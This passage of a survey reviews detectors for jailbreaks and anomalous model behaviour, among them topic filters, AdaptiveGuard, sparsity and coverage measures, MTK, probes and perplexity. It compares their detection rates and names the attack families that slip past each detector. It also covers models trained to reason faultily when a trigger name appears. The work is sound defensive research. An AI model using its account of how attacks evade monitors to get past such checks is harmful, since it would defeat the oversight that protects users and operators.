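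| Model (English requests) | On-topic questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.3% | 80.4% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |

Mistral refused more of the disguised questions than any other model, but it also refused 27% of legitimate ones. A refusal from Mistral therefore multiplies the odds that a request is a disguised off-topic one by only about 2.8. Qwen-3 missed most of the disguised questions, but it refused fewer than 1% of legitimate ones, so its refusal is stronger evidence and multiplies the odds by about 30. Lei and colleagues raised the overall score of some models considerably by adding prompts that direct the model back to its instructions or to the core of the question.

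### Learning from flagged prompts

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) flag prompts that are far from normal inputs and use them as training material. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose customer assistant faces the on-topic problem because a user might ask it how to avoid paying a toll.

Trust The Typical starts from a weakness of presence-based detectors. Llama Guard flagged 72% of a set of plainly worded unsafe prompts, but 50%, 20% and 12% of them after three kinds of disguise.

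AdaptiveGuard is a small classifier based on GPT-2 that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. Like RTV, the replacement for JBShield, it measures each prompt's Mahalanobis distance from a safe and an unsafe group. It flags a prompt as a possible new attack if both distances exceed a threshold that 99% of the training prompts stay within. The system then uses LoRA, which updates only a small set of added weights, so that the classifier learns from the flagged prompt while largely keeping what it learned earlier.

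AdaptiveGuard relies only partly on absent signals, because Yang and colleagues also trained it on 17,176 known jailbreaks to help it separate ordinary prompts from unusual ones. They tested it on 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 plainly worded prompts. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks as unusual, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. These figures imply that it also flagged about 3.5% of the plain prompts, although the threshold should have allowed about 1%.

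The detector's task may also have been easy. Yang and colleagues trained it on ordinary prompts of fewer than 100 characters, and many jailbreaks are much longer. Some of the test attacks were in code or in Zulu.

AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two updates, each on a single flagged prompt, to reach its best detection rate on other attacks of the same type. The slowest type took 38. Llama Guard, updated in the same way, needed a median of four. When one copy of AdaptiveGuard learned all ten types in sequence, it caught every test attack of each type right after learning it. Its F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, stayed at about 85% on plain prompts.

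But every prompt in the learning test was a real jailbreak that the detector had correctly flagged. If one in 1,000 prompts in real traffic were a jailbreak, only about 2.7% of flagged prompts would be jailbreaks at the error rates above, and the rest would be harmless but unusual. If the system learned to treat every flagged prompt as unsafe, it would soon block people who write in a rare language or paste in code. An attacker could also send odd but harmless prompts to teach it to refuse other users.

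This damage would not show up in the stable score on plain prompts, because those prompts are not unusual. A person or a slower classifier could label each flagged prompt before the update. Two updates are often enough for a new type of attack, so a few correct labels might be enough, but the reviewer would have to check about 37 flagged prompts to find each real jailbreak.

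## Sparse and unused activations as a warning sign

Trust The Typical and topic filters classify a request by its text. A detector can instead use the protected model's activations, which can seem "empty" or abnormal in three easily confused ways: a few values may carry most of the activation's magnitude, neurons that are usually active may stay inactive, or the whole pattern may lie far from those of known harmless inputs.

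### Three measures that can disagree

Top-k Energy measures how concentrated a hidden state is. It squares every coordinate, meaning every number in the hidden state, and gives the share of the total that belongs to the largest k% of them:

Top-k Energy = (sum of h_i² over the largest k% of coordinates) / (sum of h_i² over all coordinates)

With ten coordinates and k = 10%, the top sum includes only the largest coordinate. If all ten are equal, Top-k Energy is 0.1. If one is 3 and the other nine are 1, it is 3² / (3² + 9 × 1²) = 0.5. A higher value means a sparser hidden state. Doubling every coordinate doesn't change the value, because the measure is a ratio.

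Neuron coverage comes from software testing, where engineers check how much of a program's code their tests run. For a neural network, it is the share of neurons that reach a threshold t on at least one input in a set:

coverage = (neurons whose highest activation is at least t) / (all neurons)

A finer version splits the range of values each neuron produced on the training data into equal sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Suppose a neuron ranged from 0 to 10 in training and there are five sections. Tests that produce values of 1, 1.5 and 7 reach two of the five, so the neuron's coverage is 0.4. The simpler measure, with a threshold of 0.5, would count the neuron as fully covered.

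The third measure is the distance from known harmless activations. In the table below, the typical harmless input produces ten coordinates of 1, and a coordinate counts as active if it is at least 0.5.

| Hidden state | Top-10% Energy | Active coordinates | Distance from typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 1s | 0.1 | 10 | 0 |
| One 3 and nine 1s | 0.5 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Five 1s and five 0s | 0.2 | 5 | 2.2 |
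| Ten 3s | 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 |

The state with ten 3s is the farthest from typical but isn't sparse, because every coordinate is active. Evidence that attacks are unusual on one measure therefore doesn't show that they are unusual on the others.

### Harder inputs give sparser activations

In *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation*, Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that hidden states tend to become sparser as a model's task gets harder. In open Qwen and Llama models, they measured the last hidden state, which is the final layer's output at the last input token. They made tasks harder in four ways.

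| Kind of difficulty | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Mathematics problems at five levels (MATH-500) | Sparsity and level correlated above 0.89 in size |
| Answer choices | 10, 15 or 20 options for the same question | Sparser with more options in nearly all of 14 subjects |
| Conflicting facts | A passage that contradicts what the model learned | Top-10% Energy about 0.05 higher |
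| Length | Background text of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens | Sparser in the final layers |

Jin and colleagues' explanation is that a dense hidden state is a sign of familiarity. They trained small models from scratch on an artificial network of facts and followed one of them through 5,000 training steps. Top-5% Energy rose from about 0.275 to 0.318 in the first 1,300 steps, while the model was learning the task, then fell back to 0.278 while accuracy stayed near 75%. They suggest that a model first picks out a few useful features and later spreads well-practised patterns over many, and that unfamiliar inputs stay sparse because they are not spread in this way.

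If so, a detector could look for density as an expected signal. But the difference in the experiment was small. In the largest model, after 2,500 steps, Top-10% Energy was 45.7% on memorised facts and 46.2% on the hardest ones, and the smaller models showed no clear trend. The mathematical account of the first phase is also doubtful, because it relies on weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks a model's weights, and the experiment's listed settings don't include it.

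A bigger problem for a detector is that the effect is, in Jin and colleagues' words, "noisy on individual examples". The correlations above 0.89 appear to describe averages for the five difficulty levels, which hide most of the variation between problems. In their tests on DeepMath-103K, a collection in which each problem has its own difficulty score, Top-10% Energy correlated with difficulty at only 0.130 on a model with 3 billion parameters and 0.271 on one with 1.5 billion. In layer 8 of the smaller model, the correlation was slightly negative.

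The trend is real but of little use for judging a single prompt. If such a score were used to separate two equally large groups, and followed a bell curve in each, a correlation of 0.130 with group membership would give an AUROC of about 0.57, and 0.271 would give about 0.65. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the p-values for the DeepMath results were below 10⁻¹¹⁹, but with 10,000 problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce p-values that small.

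The results of Jin and colleagues suggest that using sparsity to detect attacks would raise many false alarms, though they did not test such a detector. A competition problem, a long contract and an article full of errors are all harmless inputs of the kinds that made hidden states sparser. Suppose a threshold flags 1% of short, easy inputs and 30% of long documents, and one harmless input in ten is a long document. The overall false-positive rate is then 3.9%, and about three quarters of the false alarms come from long documents. If the detector catches 40% of attacks, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by about 10, rather than the 40 that a test on short inputs would suggest.

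A short malicious request in plain English may be easier for the model to process than a harmless contract. In a side experiment, Jin and colleagues put different text before simple questions, such as one about the colour of mangoes. Top-10% Energy averaged 0.67 after a true sentence on a related subject, 0.69 after a false one, and 0.82 after a single random word. A sparsity detector might therefore detect an attack that contains strings of nonsense but miss one in fluent prose. It might also flag a harmless message with a stray word.

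### Jailbreaks activate extra neurons

An early study of neuron coverage in language models found that jailbreaks increased coverage, which is almost the opposite of leaving neurons unused. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured coverage on four open models with 1,500 ordinary questions, then replaced 500 of them with either jailbreaks or plainly harmful questions. Averaged over the models, the jailbreaks raised coverage in the attention layers by 10.7%, while the harmful questions lowered it by 0.1%.

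Jailbreaks therefore activated neurons that ordinary questions did not. Coverage counts a neuron if any input in the set activates it, so these figures can't show whether each jailbreak also left some of the usual neurons unused. The plainly harmful questions barely changed coverage, which suggests the extra activity came more from the jailbreaks' unusual wording and format than from their harmful requests. In the models' other main type of layer, replacing 500 questions with jailbreaks lowered coverage by only 0.5% on average.

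Zhou and colleagues did not test range-based coverage. They would have needed the range of every neuron over a model's training data, and storing the hidden states for 8,000 queries already took 5.2 terabytes.

They also built a detector, whose average accuracy of 93.61% became the study's best-known result. It counts the active neurons in each attention layer and passes the counts to a small neural network, which they trained on 2,500 ordinary questions and 2,500 jailbreaks. This makes it a presence-based detector, although its inputs measure activity. The average weights six sets equally, four of attacks and two of harmless questions, so it is a poor measure of false alarms.

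On Llama 2 7B, the detector caught 97% of jailbreaks from the collection that supplied its training examples. It wrongly flagged 4.4% of ordinary questions from the familiar harmless collection and 8.6% from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. On Pythia 12B, it flagged 17.9% of the TruthfulQA questions. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak and the detector wrongly flagged 8.6% of the rest, about 1% of the prompts it flagged would be jailbreaks.

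Later work gives more reason to think that coverage mostly measures novelty. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) compared seven coverage measures on five language models, from the older BERT and GPT-2 types to Llama. Inputs that made a model answer wrongly added only 0.32% more coverage than noisy inputs. The measures were better at judging variety, behaving as expected in 26 of 33 configurations when the researchers varied the diversity of the inputs and in 30 of 33 when they varied the balance between categories. This makes the measures more useful for designing test sets than for detecting attacks.

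### Checking for the expected features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers have also looked for anomalies in the features of sparse autoencoders, the networks that Yeo and colleagues used to study refusal. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the standard form:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line turns the hidden state h into a much longer list of features, z, and the function σ leaves most of them at zero. The second line uses the features to rebuild the hidden state as ĥ. The autoencoder learns the W and b terms in training. A detector can check whether the active features are the expected ones, or whether ĥ is close to h.

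Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, checked for expected features in image classifiers. Their method, SAID, trains a sparse autoencoder on each of several layers and stores the average features for each class. When the classifier labels a new image, SAID measures the cosine similarity between the image's features and the stored average for that label at each layer. It flags the image if the similarity, averaged over the layers, is low.

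Suppose there are three features, for fur, a snout and wheels, and images of dogs average (0.8, 0.6, 0). If the classifier calls a new image a dog and its features are (0.6, 0, 0.8), its similarity to that average is only 0.48, because the snout is missing and there are wheels instead. SAID's autoencoders keep a fixed number of features active, 128 or 384 out of 2,048 on one of the two classifiers, so an image can have the wrong active features but not too few.

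On eight sets of images outside the familiar classes, SAID averaged an AUROC of 0.924 on the ViT classifier, compared with 0.894 for the next best method. On ResNet-50, an older design, it led by only 0.896 to 0.893. SAID did best on images very different from the training photographs, such as handwritten digits, where its AUROC on ViT was 0.986. On SSB-Hard, whose images closely resemble the familiar classes, it scored 0.726 and missed 84% of the images when the threshold was set to let 95% of ordinary images pass.

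A fluent malicious prompt is probably more like an SSB-Hard image than a handwritten digit. Karmacharya and colleagues tested only images. Adapting SAID to a chatbot would require a replacement for the predicted class, because a chatbot doesn't sort prompts into a fixed list of classes. The image results suggest that a detector shouldn't rely on the last layer alone. Adding earlier layers improved SAID on every test set, although the link between sparsity and difficulty was clear only near the end of the model.

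### Why reconstruction error can miss anomalies

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, showed that an autoencoder trained only on normal data can rebuild some very strange inputs perfectly. An alarm based on reconstruction error, the average squared difference between an input and its rebuilt version, would miss those inputs. Reconstruction error seems a natural alarm score because such an autoencoder should rebuild normal inputs well and strange ones badly.

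If every normal example has two equal coordinates, such as (1, 1) or (2, 2), an autoencoder can store each example as a single number, the average of its coordinates, and rebuild it by writing that number twice.

| Input | Stored number | Rebuilt input | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2 | (2, 2) | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 2 | (2, 2) | 1 |
| (100, 100) | 100 | (100, 100) | 0 |

The autoencoder has learned which line the normal examples lie on, but not where on that line they stop. A detector using its error would flag (3, 1), which is close to the normal examples, but pass (100, 100). Bouman and Heskes prove that a fully trained linear autoencoder has low error on some points arbitrarily far from the normal data.

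They found the same failure in a nonlinear autoencoder trained on images of the handwritten digits 4, 5 and 7. They constructed an image that resembled none of the three digits and had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any normal image was 8.47. The detector would rank this image as more normal than every image it was trained on.

Such failures did not appear in every run. They depended on the choice of digits and the random starting point of training, and some appeared or disappeared from one pass through the data to the next. Someone who has only normal examples can't reliably tell whether a particular autoencoder will fail on future anomalies. Bouman and Heskes recommend that anyone planning to use an autoencoder at least search for anomalies that it rebuilds well.

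The proof covers autoencoders that compress the data into fewer numbers. Sparse autoencoders for language models have far more features than input coordinates, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. But their training also rewards good reconstruction without penalising it on attacks. If the training text includes most of the words and ideas in an attack, low reconstruction error on that attack would be unsurprising.

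### Faulty reasoning in "quirky" models

A fairer test of these methods would compare normal and abnormal behaviour on equally difficult inputs. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) came close to this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty shortcut when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The tasks included arithmetic, city populations and judging the sentiment of a text.

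The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-group names. Johnston and colleagues then tested them on hard questions with twelve other names from each group. A detector that responded only to difficulty would have an AUROC of about 0.5, because both groups of test questions were hard. The table gives the average AUROC over many detectors and the best single result.

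| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

The best detectors were perfect on addition and multiplication, but average performance on sentiment was close to guessing for both models. The "best" columns somewhat overstate how well detection would work in practice, since an operator would have to choose a detector before seeing the results. On some other tasks, Llama never properly learned the faulty behaviour, so there was little for a detector to find. However, detection on Llama was also poor for populations and sentiment, where it did learn the behaviour.

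The poorer detection on populations may be partly due to a shift in the answers, because the share of questions whose correct answer was "true" differed sharply between the easy and hard sets. But the same shift affected Mistral, where detection worked well. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector was effective across all models and tasks.

Using more interpretable features did not help much. One detector counted the sparse-autoencoder features that a test input activated but no normal example had. Across tasks and layers, its performance correlated at 0.99 with that of Mahalanobis distance (which RTV also uses) computed on the raw activations. On Llama, their average AUROCs were 0.737 and 0.741.

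It is also unclear how much the detectors responded to faulty reasoning. The shortcut sometimes gives the right answer by luck, and on Llama the distance detector averaged 0.750 on those questions and 0.712 on questions where the shortcut gave the wrong answer. The detector may have reacted partly to the type of name. An earlier version of the test used only "Alice" and "Bob", and on Mistral the distance detector generally did as well or better on that version, probably because it could recognise the name itself.

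Detection worked best when the activations for the two groups of names formed well-separated clusters. No detector did well when the separation was below a certain level, and few did badly when it was ten times that level. An operator could check the separation before relying on a detector, but measuring it requires labelled examples of the abnormal behaviour.

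## A detector built on normal prompts, retested on real users

Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) is a jailbreak detector that follows a prompt through every layer of a model and flags it if its path differs from those of harmless prompts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* and reported strong results in June. In November, *Beyond AUROC* ran the released code on prompts from real chatbot users and found that MTK caught far fewer attacks when its false alarms were limited.

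### From neighbouring prompts to an alarm

MTK compares each new prompt with 1,600 reference prompts. Half are harmless, including 200 that merely sound alarming. The other half are openly malicious requests, but none are jailbreaks. At each layer, MTK takes the hidden state of the new prompt's last token and sorts the reference prompts by their distance from it. It then averages the positions of the ten nearest harmless ones. *Beyond AUROC* writes this average, called the rank, as

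r = (k + 1) / 2 + (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k) / k

Here k is the number of harmless neighbours, normally 10, and m_j is the number of malicious prompts closer than the j-th nearest harmless one.

Suppose k = 3 and the six nearest reference prompts are, in order, harmless, malicious, harmless, malicious, malicious and harmless. The harmless ones are in positions 1, 3 and 6, which average 3.33. The formula gives the same result: (3 + 1) / 2 + (0 + 1 + 3) / 3 = 3.33. If the three nearest were all harmless, the rank would be 2, the lowest possible. With k = 10, the rank can range from 5.5 to 805.5.

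A prompt's path is its list of ranks, one for each layer. Zhang and colleagues expect harmless prompts to have low ranks in every layer. They expect a jailbreak's rank to fluctuate, because the prompt tends to be closer to malicious requests in the middle layers and then move towards harmless ones as the model prepares to comply.

An isolation forest scores the path. It consists of 500 decision trees built only from the paths of harmless prompts. Each tree splits the paths at a random cut-off in a random layer, and keeps splitting them this way until each path is alone. Unusual paths take fewer cuts to isolate. For example, if one harmless prompt has a rank of 300 at some layer and all the others have ranks between 6 and 20, a random cut-off between 6 and 300 isolates that prompt immediately about 95% of the time. A new prompt goes through the same cuts, and the fewer it takes to reach the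 end of a branch, the higher its alarm score.

MTK therefore mixes both kinds of evidence. It needs the malicious prompts, because without them every m_j would be 0 and every prompt would have the same rank at every layer. But it flags a prompt that departs from the normal path in either direction, so a prompt could look suspicious because it has unusually few malicious neighbours.

### The original results

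Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on four models and found average AUROCs between 0.923 and 0.953 across ten attacks. They also set a threshold that flagged 5% of prompts from Dolly, the collection of general instructions that Trust The Typical also uses. With this threshold, MTK caught 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2, which add an optimised string of text to a request, and flagged only 2% of alarming but harmless prompts from OR-Bench. However, many of MTK's harmless reference prompts also come from Dolly and OR-Bench, so these two false-positive rates may not hold for other prompts.

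MTK did fairly well against attackers who knew how it worked. A rank changes in jumps, so an attacker can't follow its gradient as usual, and the researchers had to optimise three smoother substitutes instead. In their main comparison on Llama 2, 72% of the adapted attacks worked on the model and MTK caught 76%, which left about 17% that would both work and escape detection. The average for four other detectors, each facing an attack adapted to it, was 60%. The researchers acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

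### Thresholds set on tidy prompts

*Beyond AUROC* set MTK's threshold on 200 Dolly prompts, again aiming for 5% false positives. On other Dolly prompts, the false positive rate stayed close to 5%. On harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' messages to a chatbot, it was 11.6% with Llama 3, 23.6% with Llama 2, 25.2% with Vicuna and 27.2% with Mistral. Setting the threshold on only 200 prompts could plausibly raise the rate to about 9% by chance, but not to these levels.

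The threshold was too low because it was set on Dolly prompts, which are tidy instructions and got lower alarm scores than real messages. The small number of prompts was not the cause, since thresholds set on equally small samples from ToxicChat gave fewer false positives. Other detectors had the same problem. *Beyond AUROC* tested five detectors on four models, and 19 of the 20 combinations had false positive rates above 5% on WildChat, a second collection of real conversations.

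Setting the threshold on real traffic is the obvious remedy, but it makes MTK miss more attacks. When the researchers set it with about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts, MTK flagged 3.2% to 5.4% of a separate ToxicChat sample. Its average detection rate over twelve attack families fell from 96.5% to 57.0% on Llama 2, and from 93.3% to 74.2% on Llama 3. For a GCG-style attack on Llama 2, detection fell from 93% to 43%.

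On Llama 2, an alarm from MTK multiplied the odds of an attack by about 4 at the old threshold and about 11 at the new one. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the share of alarms caused by real jailbreaks would rise from 0.4% to 1%. Both factors are well below the 19 that a 95% detection rate and 5% false positives would give.

### High AUROC with almost no detection

MTK's AUROC stayed high in the retest, averaging between 0.912 and 0.962 on the four models. Its detection rates varied much more. The table shows the share of attacks it caught with the ToxicChat thresholds. SAA, like GCG, adds an optimised string to a request, and DrAttack breaks a request into parts. The AUROC was at least 0.85 for every combination of model and individual attack family shown.

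| Attack family | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 11.4% | 0.2% | 100% | 2.6% |
| Requests in Zulu | 3.4% | 75.2% | 68.8% | 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 93.6% | 95.6% | 10.8% | 74.4% |
| DrAttack | 58.4% | 86.2% | 12.4% | 78.8% |
| PAIR | 76.8% | 82.8% | 90.6% | 72.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 57.0% | 74.2% | 60.8% | 55.4% |

On Llama 3, MTK caught only one of 500 SAA prompts, although its AUROC on them was 0.918. This can happen if nearly all the SAA prompts score higher than about 92% of harmless prompts but lower than the top 5% of them. On Llama 2, the SAA scores were so close together that raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% would have raised detection from 11.4% to 100%.

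To check whether the single request repeated in the SAA set explained the result, the researchers built 850 more prompts with different requests. On Llama 3, MTK caught 0.7% of these prompts, compared with 96.9% of the same requests without the optimised string. The string made the prompts look more normal to MTK, even though no ordinary user would write it.

The ranks help explain this. On Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna, SAA prompts had fewer malicious neighbours than harmless prompts did. Because a rank can't fall below 5.5, a path with very few malicious neighbours may not look much different from a normal one.

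### Five detectors at a 1% false-positive rate

*Beyond AUROC* also compared MTK with three other detectors that use the model's internals, and with one that uses only the text.

The linear probe is presence-based and trained on MTK's own 1,600 reference prompts, so comparing the two shows how well each method works with the same data. GradSafe computes a prompt's gradient, which describes how training on the prompt would change the model's weights, and compares it with the gradients of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect measures the cosine similarity between a prompt's hidden states and a refusal direction, and flags the prompt if the similarity is high.

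The text-only detector uses perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it) ]

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. The windowed version measures perplexity over short sections of text, so that fluent sentences elsewhere don't mask a run of nonsense in the average. Perplexity is close to an absence-based signal because it flags a lack of predictable wording and requires no examples of attacks.

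The table shows average detection over the twelve families, with thresholds set on ToxicChat to allow 1% false positives.

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 12.5% | 17.4% | 16.0% | 36.9% |
| Linear probe | 36.3% | 41.6% | 28.6% | 18.8% |
| GradSafe | 22.0% | 20.0% | 17.8% | 21.3% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.9% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 26.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 17.1% | 16.0% | 12.3% | 8.5% |

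No internal detector caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average. Even at that rate, if one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak and the detector flagged exactly 1% of harmless prompts, only about 4% of its alarms would be real.

MTK had a higher average AUROC than the probe on Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, and caught more attacks on those models at a 5% false-positive rate. At 1%, it caught more attacks only on Vicuna, where its actual false-positive rate was 2.0%. This suggests that real users send many harmless prompts with unusual paths, and that these account for most of the few false positives allowed at 1%. The probe learned from malicious examples which differences matter, and at 1% that seems to have helped more than sensitivity to anything unusual.

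HiddenDetect's poor results are unsurprising, since many jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal. On Llama 3, its AUROC for SAA was 0.090, so SAA prompts nearly always showed less of the signal than harmless prompts. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.910 on Llama 3 but give only 0.235 on Llama 2. The comparison is not entirely fair to HiddenDetect or GradSafe, because the researchers had to adapt HiddenDetect to these models and GradSafe to all but Llama 2.

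Perplexity misses different attacks than the internal detectors do. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught every SAA prompt on three models, while the internal detectors caught almost none. On the same three models, it caught an average of only about 4% to 10% of prompts from the other eleven attack families, since many of those attacks are fluent. It could still be a useful addition to an internal detector because it takes little extra compute.

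### What the reference prompts change

MTK's detection of a family can depend almost entirely on its choice of reference prompts. *Beyond AUROC* replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with SAA-style prompts that were not in the test set. As a control, the researchers instead replaced 200 with ordinary malicious requests. Each time, they rebuilt the isolation forest and reset the threshold to 5%. Each figure is an average over three sets of reference prompts.

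| Model | SAA caught, ordinary replacements | SAA caught, SAA-style replacements | Other families caught, ordinary replacements | Other families caught, SAA-style replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the new reference prompts raised detection of SAA from almost nothing to 100%, and lowered average detection of the other families by 6 to 7 percentage points. On Mistral, they did not improve detection of SAA and reduced detection of the other families to almost nothing. *Beyond AUROC* doesn't explain the Mistral result. The new prompts may have been close to many harmless ones, which would make normal paths more varied and attacks less distinctive.

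The successful repairs required knowing what the attack looked like, so MTK lost its advantage of needing no examples of jailbreaks. An operator who adds a new attack to the reference prompts also has to recheck the old attacks.

Random variation in the choice of reference prompts also affects detection. On Mistral, the SAA detection rate ranged from 0% to 100% when the reference prompts were redrawn from the same sources, with the test prompts and the forest's random settings held fixed. Zhang and colleagues concluded that MTK is robust to the choice of reference prompts, but they measured this with AUROC, which can stay steady while detection at a threshold varies widely.

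The released code fixes one random seed for each model, and that seed determines the reference prompts, among other things. Compared with 50 runs using other or identical seeds, the fixed seed had the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. *Beyond AUROC* draws no conclusion about how the seeds were chosen. But arbitrary seeds would very rarely score this high, so MTK's published averages are probably near the top of what the method can produce.

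### Leaving out a whole dataset

The probe's lead at 1% doesn't mean that trained classifiers handle unfamiliar prompts well. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested this with 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Ordinary cross-validation mixes the datasets, splits the mixture into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, so every test prompt closely resembles some of the training prompts. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all the datasets except one, tests on that one, and repeats this for each dataset.

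Linear probes on four models had AUROCs of 0.996 to 0.999 in cross-validation but 0.829 to 0.920 in leave-one-dataset-out testing, so cross-validation overstated AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Some of this gap may arise because the calculation pools scores from classifiers trained on different data, whose scales may not match. But accuracy on single datasets also fell, by up to 25 points. Results on one model did not reliably predict results on another. The probe detected 98.9% of the injections in InjecAgent on Llama 3.1 8B and none on a small Qwen model.

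The Llama probe was also less accurate on unfamiliar harmless data. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails when its training data included other emails from that collection, and 17.4% when it included none. MTK had a similar problem with ToxicChat, although the probe also learned from malicious examples.

A likely reason for the gap is that many datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a classifier can do well by recognising the dataset. Fomin looked for such shortcuts among sparse-autoencoder features by checking how much of each feature's weight survives when a dataset is missing:

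retention of feature j = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of (weight of j without dataset i) / (weight of j with all datasets)

If a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the data, and weights of 1.9, 2.1 and 0.3 when each of three datasets is left out in turn, its retention is 0.3 / 2.0 = 0.15. Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. By that standard, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and other reasonable choices gave between 14% and 56%.

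Removing the shortcuts does not fix the problem. When Fomin deleted the 14 shortcut features on Llama, AUROC changed by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Seven standard remedies changed average accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The direction that separates malicious from harmless prompts partly overlaps with the directions that identify datasets, so removing one also damages the other.

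In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) had more success by changing the input. They add a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify it as malicious or benign, and read the probe at the end of that instruction. The model's reply to the user stays the same. In leave-one-dataset-out tests at 1% false positives, this raised the average detection rate from 31% to 51% on Llama, from 18% to 42% on Gemma and from 30% to 35% on Qwen. But on one set of injections, Qwen's detection rate fell from 14.9% to 0.5%.

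### Harmless prompts on dangerous subjects

Real users also ask harmless questions about poisons, crimes and weapons, and a detector may flag them for their wording alone. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes by having GPT-4o rewrite malicious prompts into harmless ones with the same sentence structure. For example, a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the rewritten prompts. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, the probes they retested flagged at most 17%. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, such as how to "kill" a computer process.

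One might hope that a signal from the model's own processing would depend less on wording. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, studied how a model's uncertainty changes as it reads a prompt. At a middle layer, they converted each token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token and calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ p × log p

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Their best-known score is the share of token-to-token steps at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction is down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma.

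When the harmless prompts were everyday requests and another harmless collection, this score had average AUROCs of 0.941 on Llama, 0.941 on Qwen and 0.759 on Gemma. The AUROCs fell to 0.348, 0.347 and 0.436 when the researchers switched to JailbreakBench's harmless prompts, which cover the same sorts of subjects as harmful ones, such as how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. All three are below 0.5, so these harmless prompts usually scored as more harmful than the harmful ones.

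Despite the study's title, its harmful examples were mostly plain requests from standard test sets, and it didn't check whether any got a harmful answer. It also didn't compare the detector with simple measures such as prompt length, which may explain part of the original success. Nikolenko and colleagues argue that the drop doesn't imply more false alarms in typical use, where most requests are routine. That may be true of a general chatbot, but a hospital's assistant could receive questions about medical waste every day.

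## Asking a language model what is missing

Most of the detectors described so far calculate a score from a prompt's text or from a model's activations. An operator could instead have a language model read an input and report anything that should be there but isn't. This needs no access to activations, and a person can easily check an alarm that names the missing item. But models are much worse at noticing omissions than additions, and rewording the question helps less than giving them a list of things to look for.

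### Finding deleted lines

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested the simplest version of this task. Models received an original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and had to list the deleted lines. The documents were poems, sequences of numbers, and pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). A short program that compares the two texts could solve the task perfectly.

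The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of listed lines that were really deleted) and recall (the share of deleted lines that the model listed):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If ten lines are missing and a model lists eight, six of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67.

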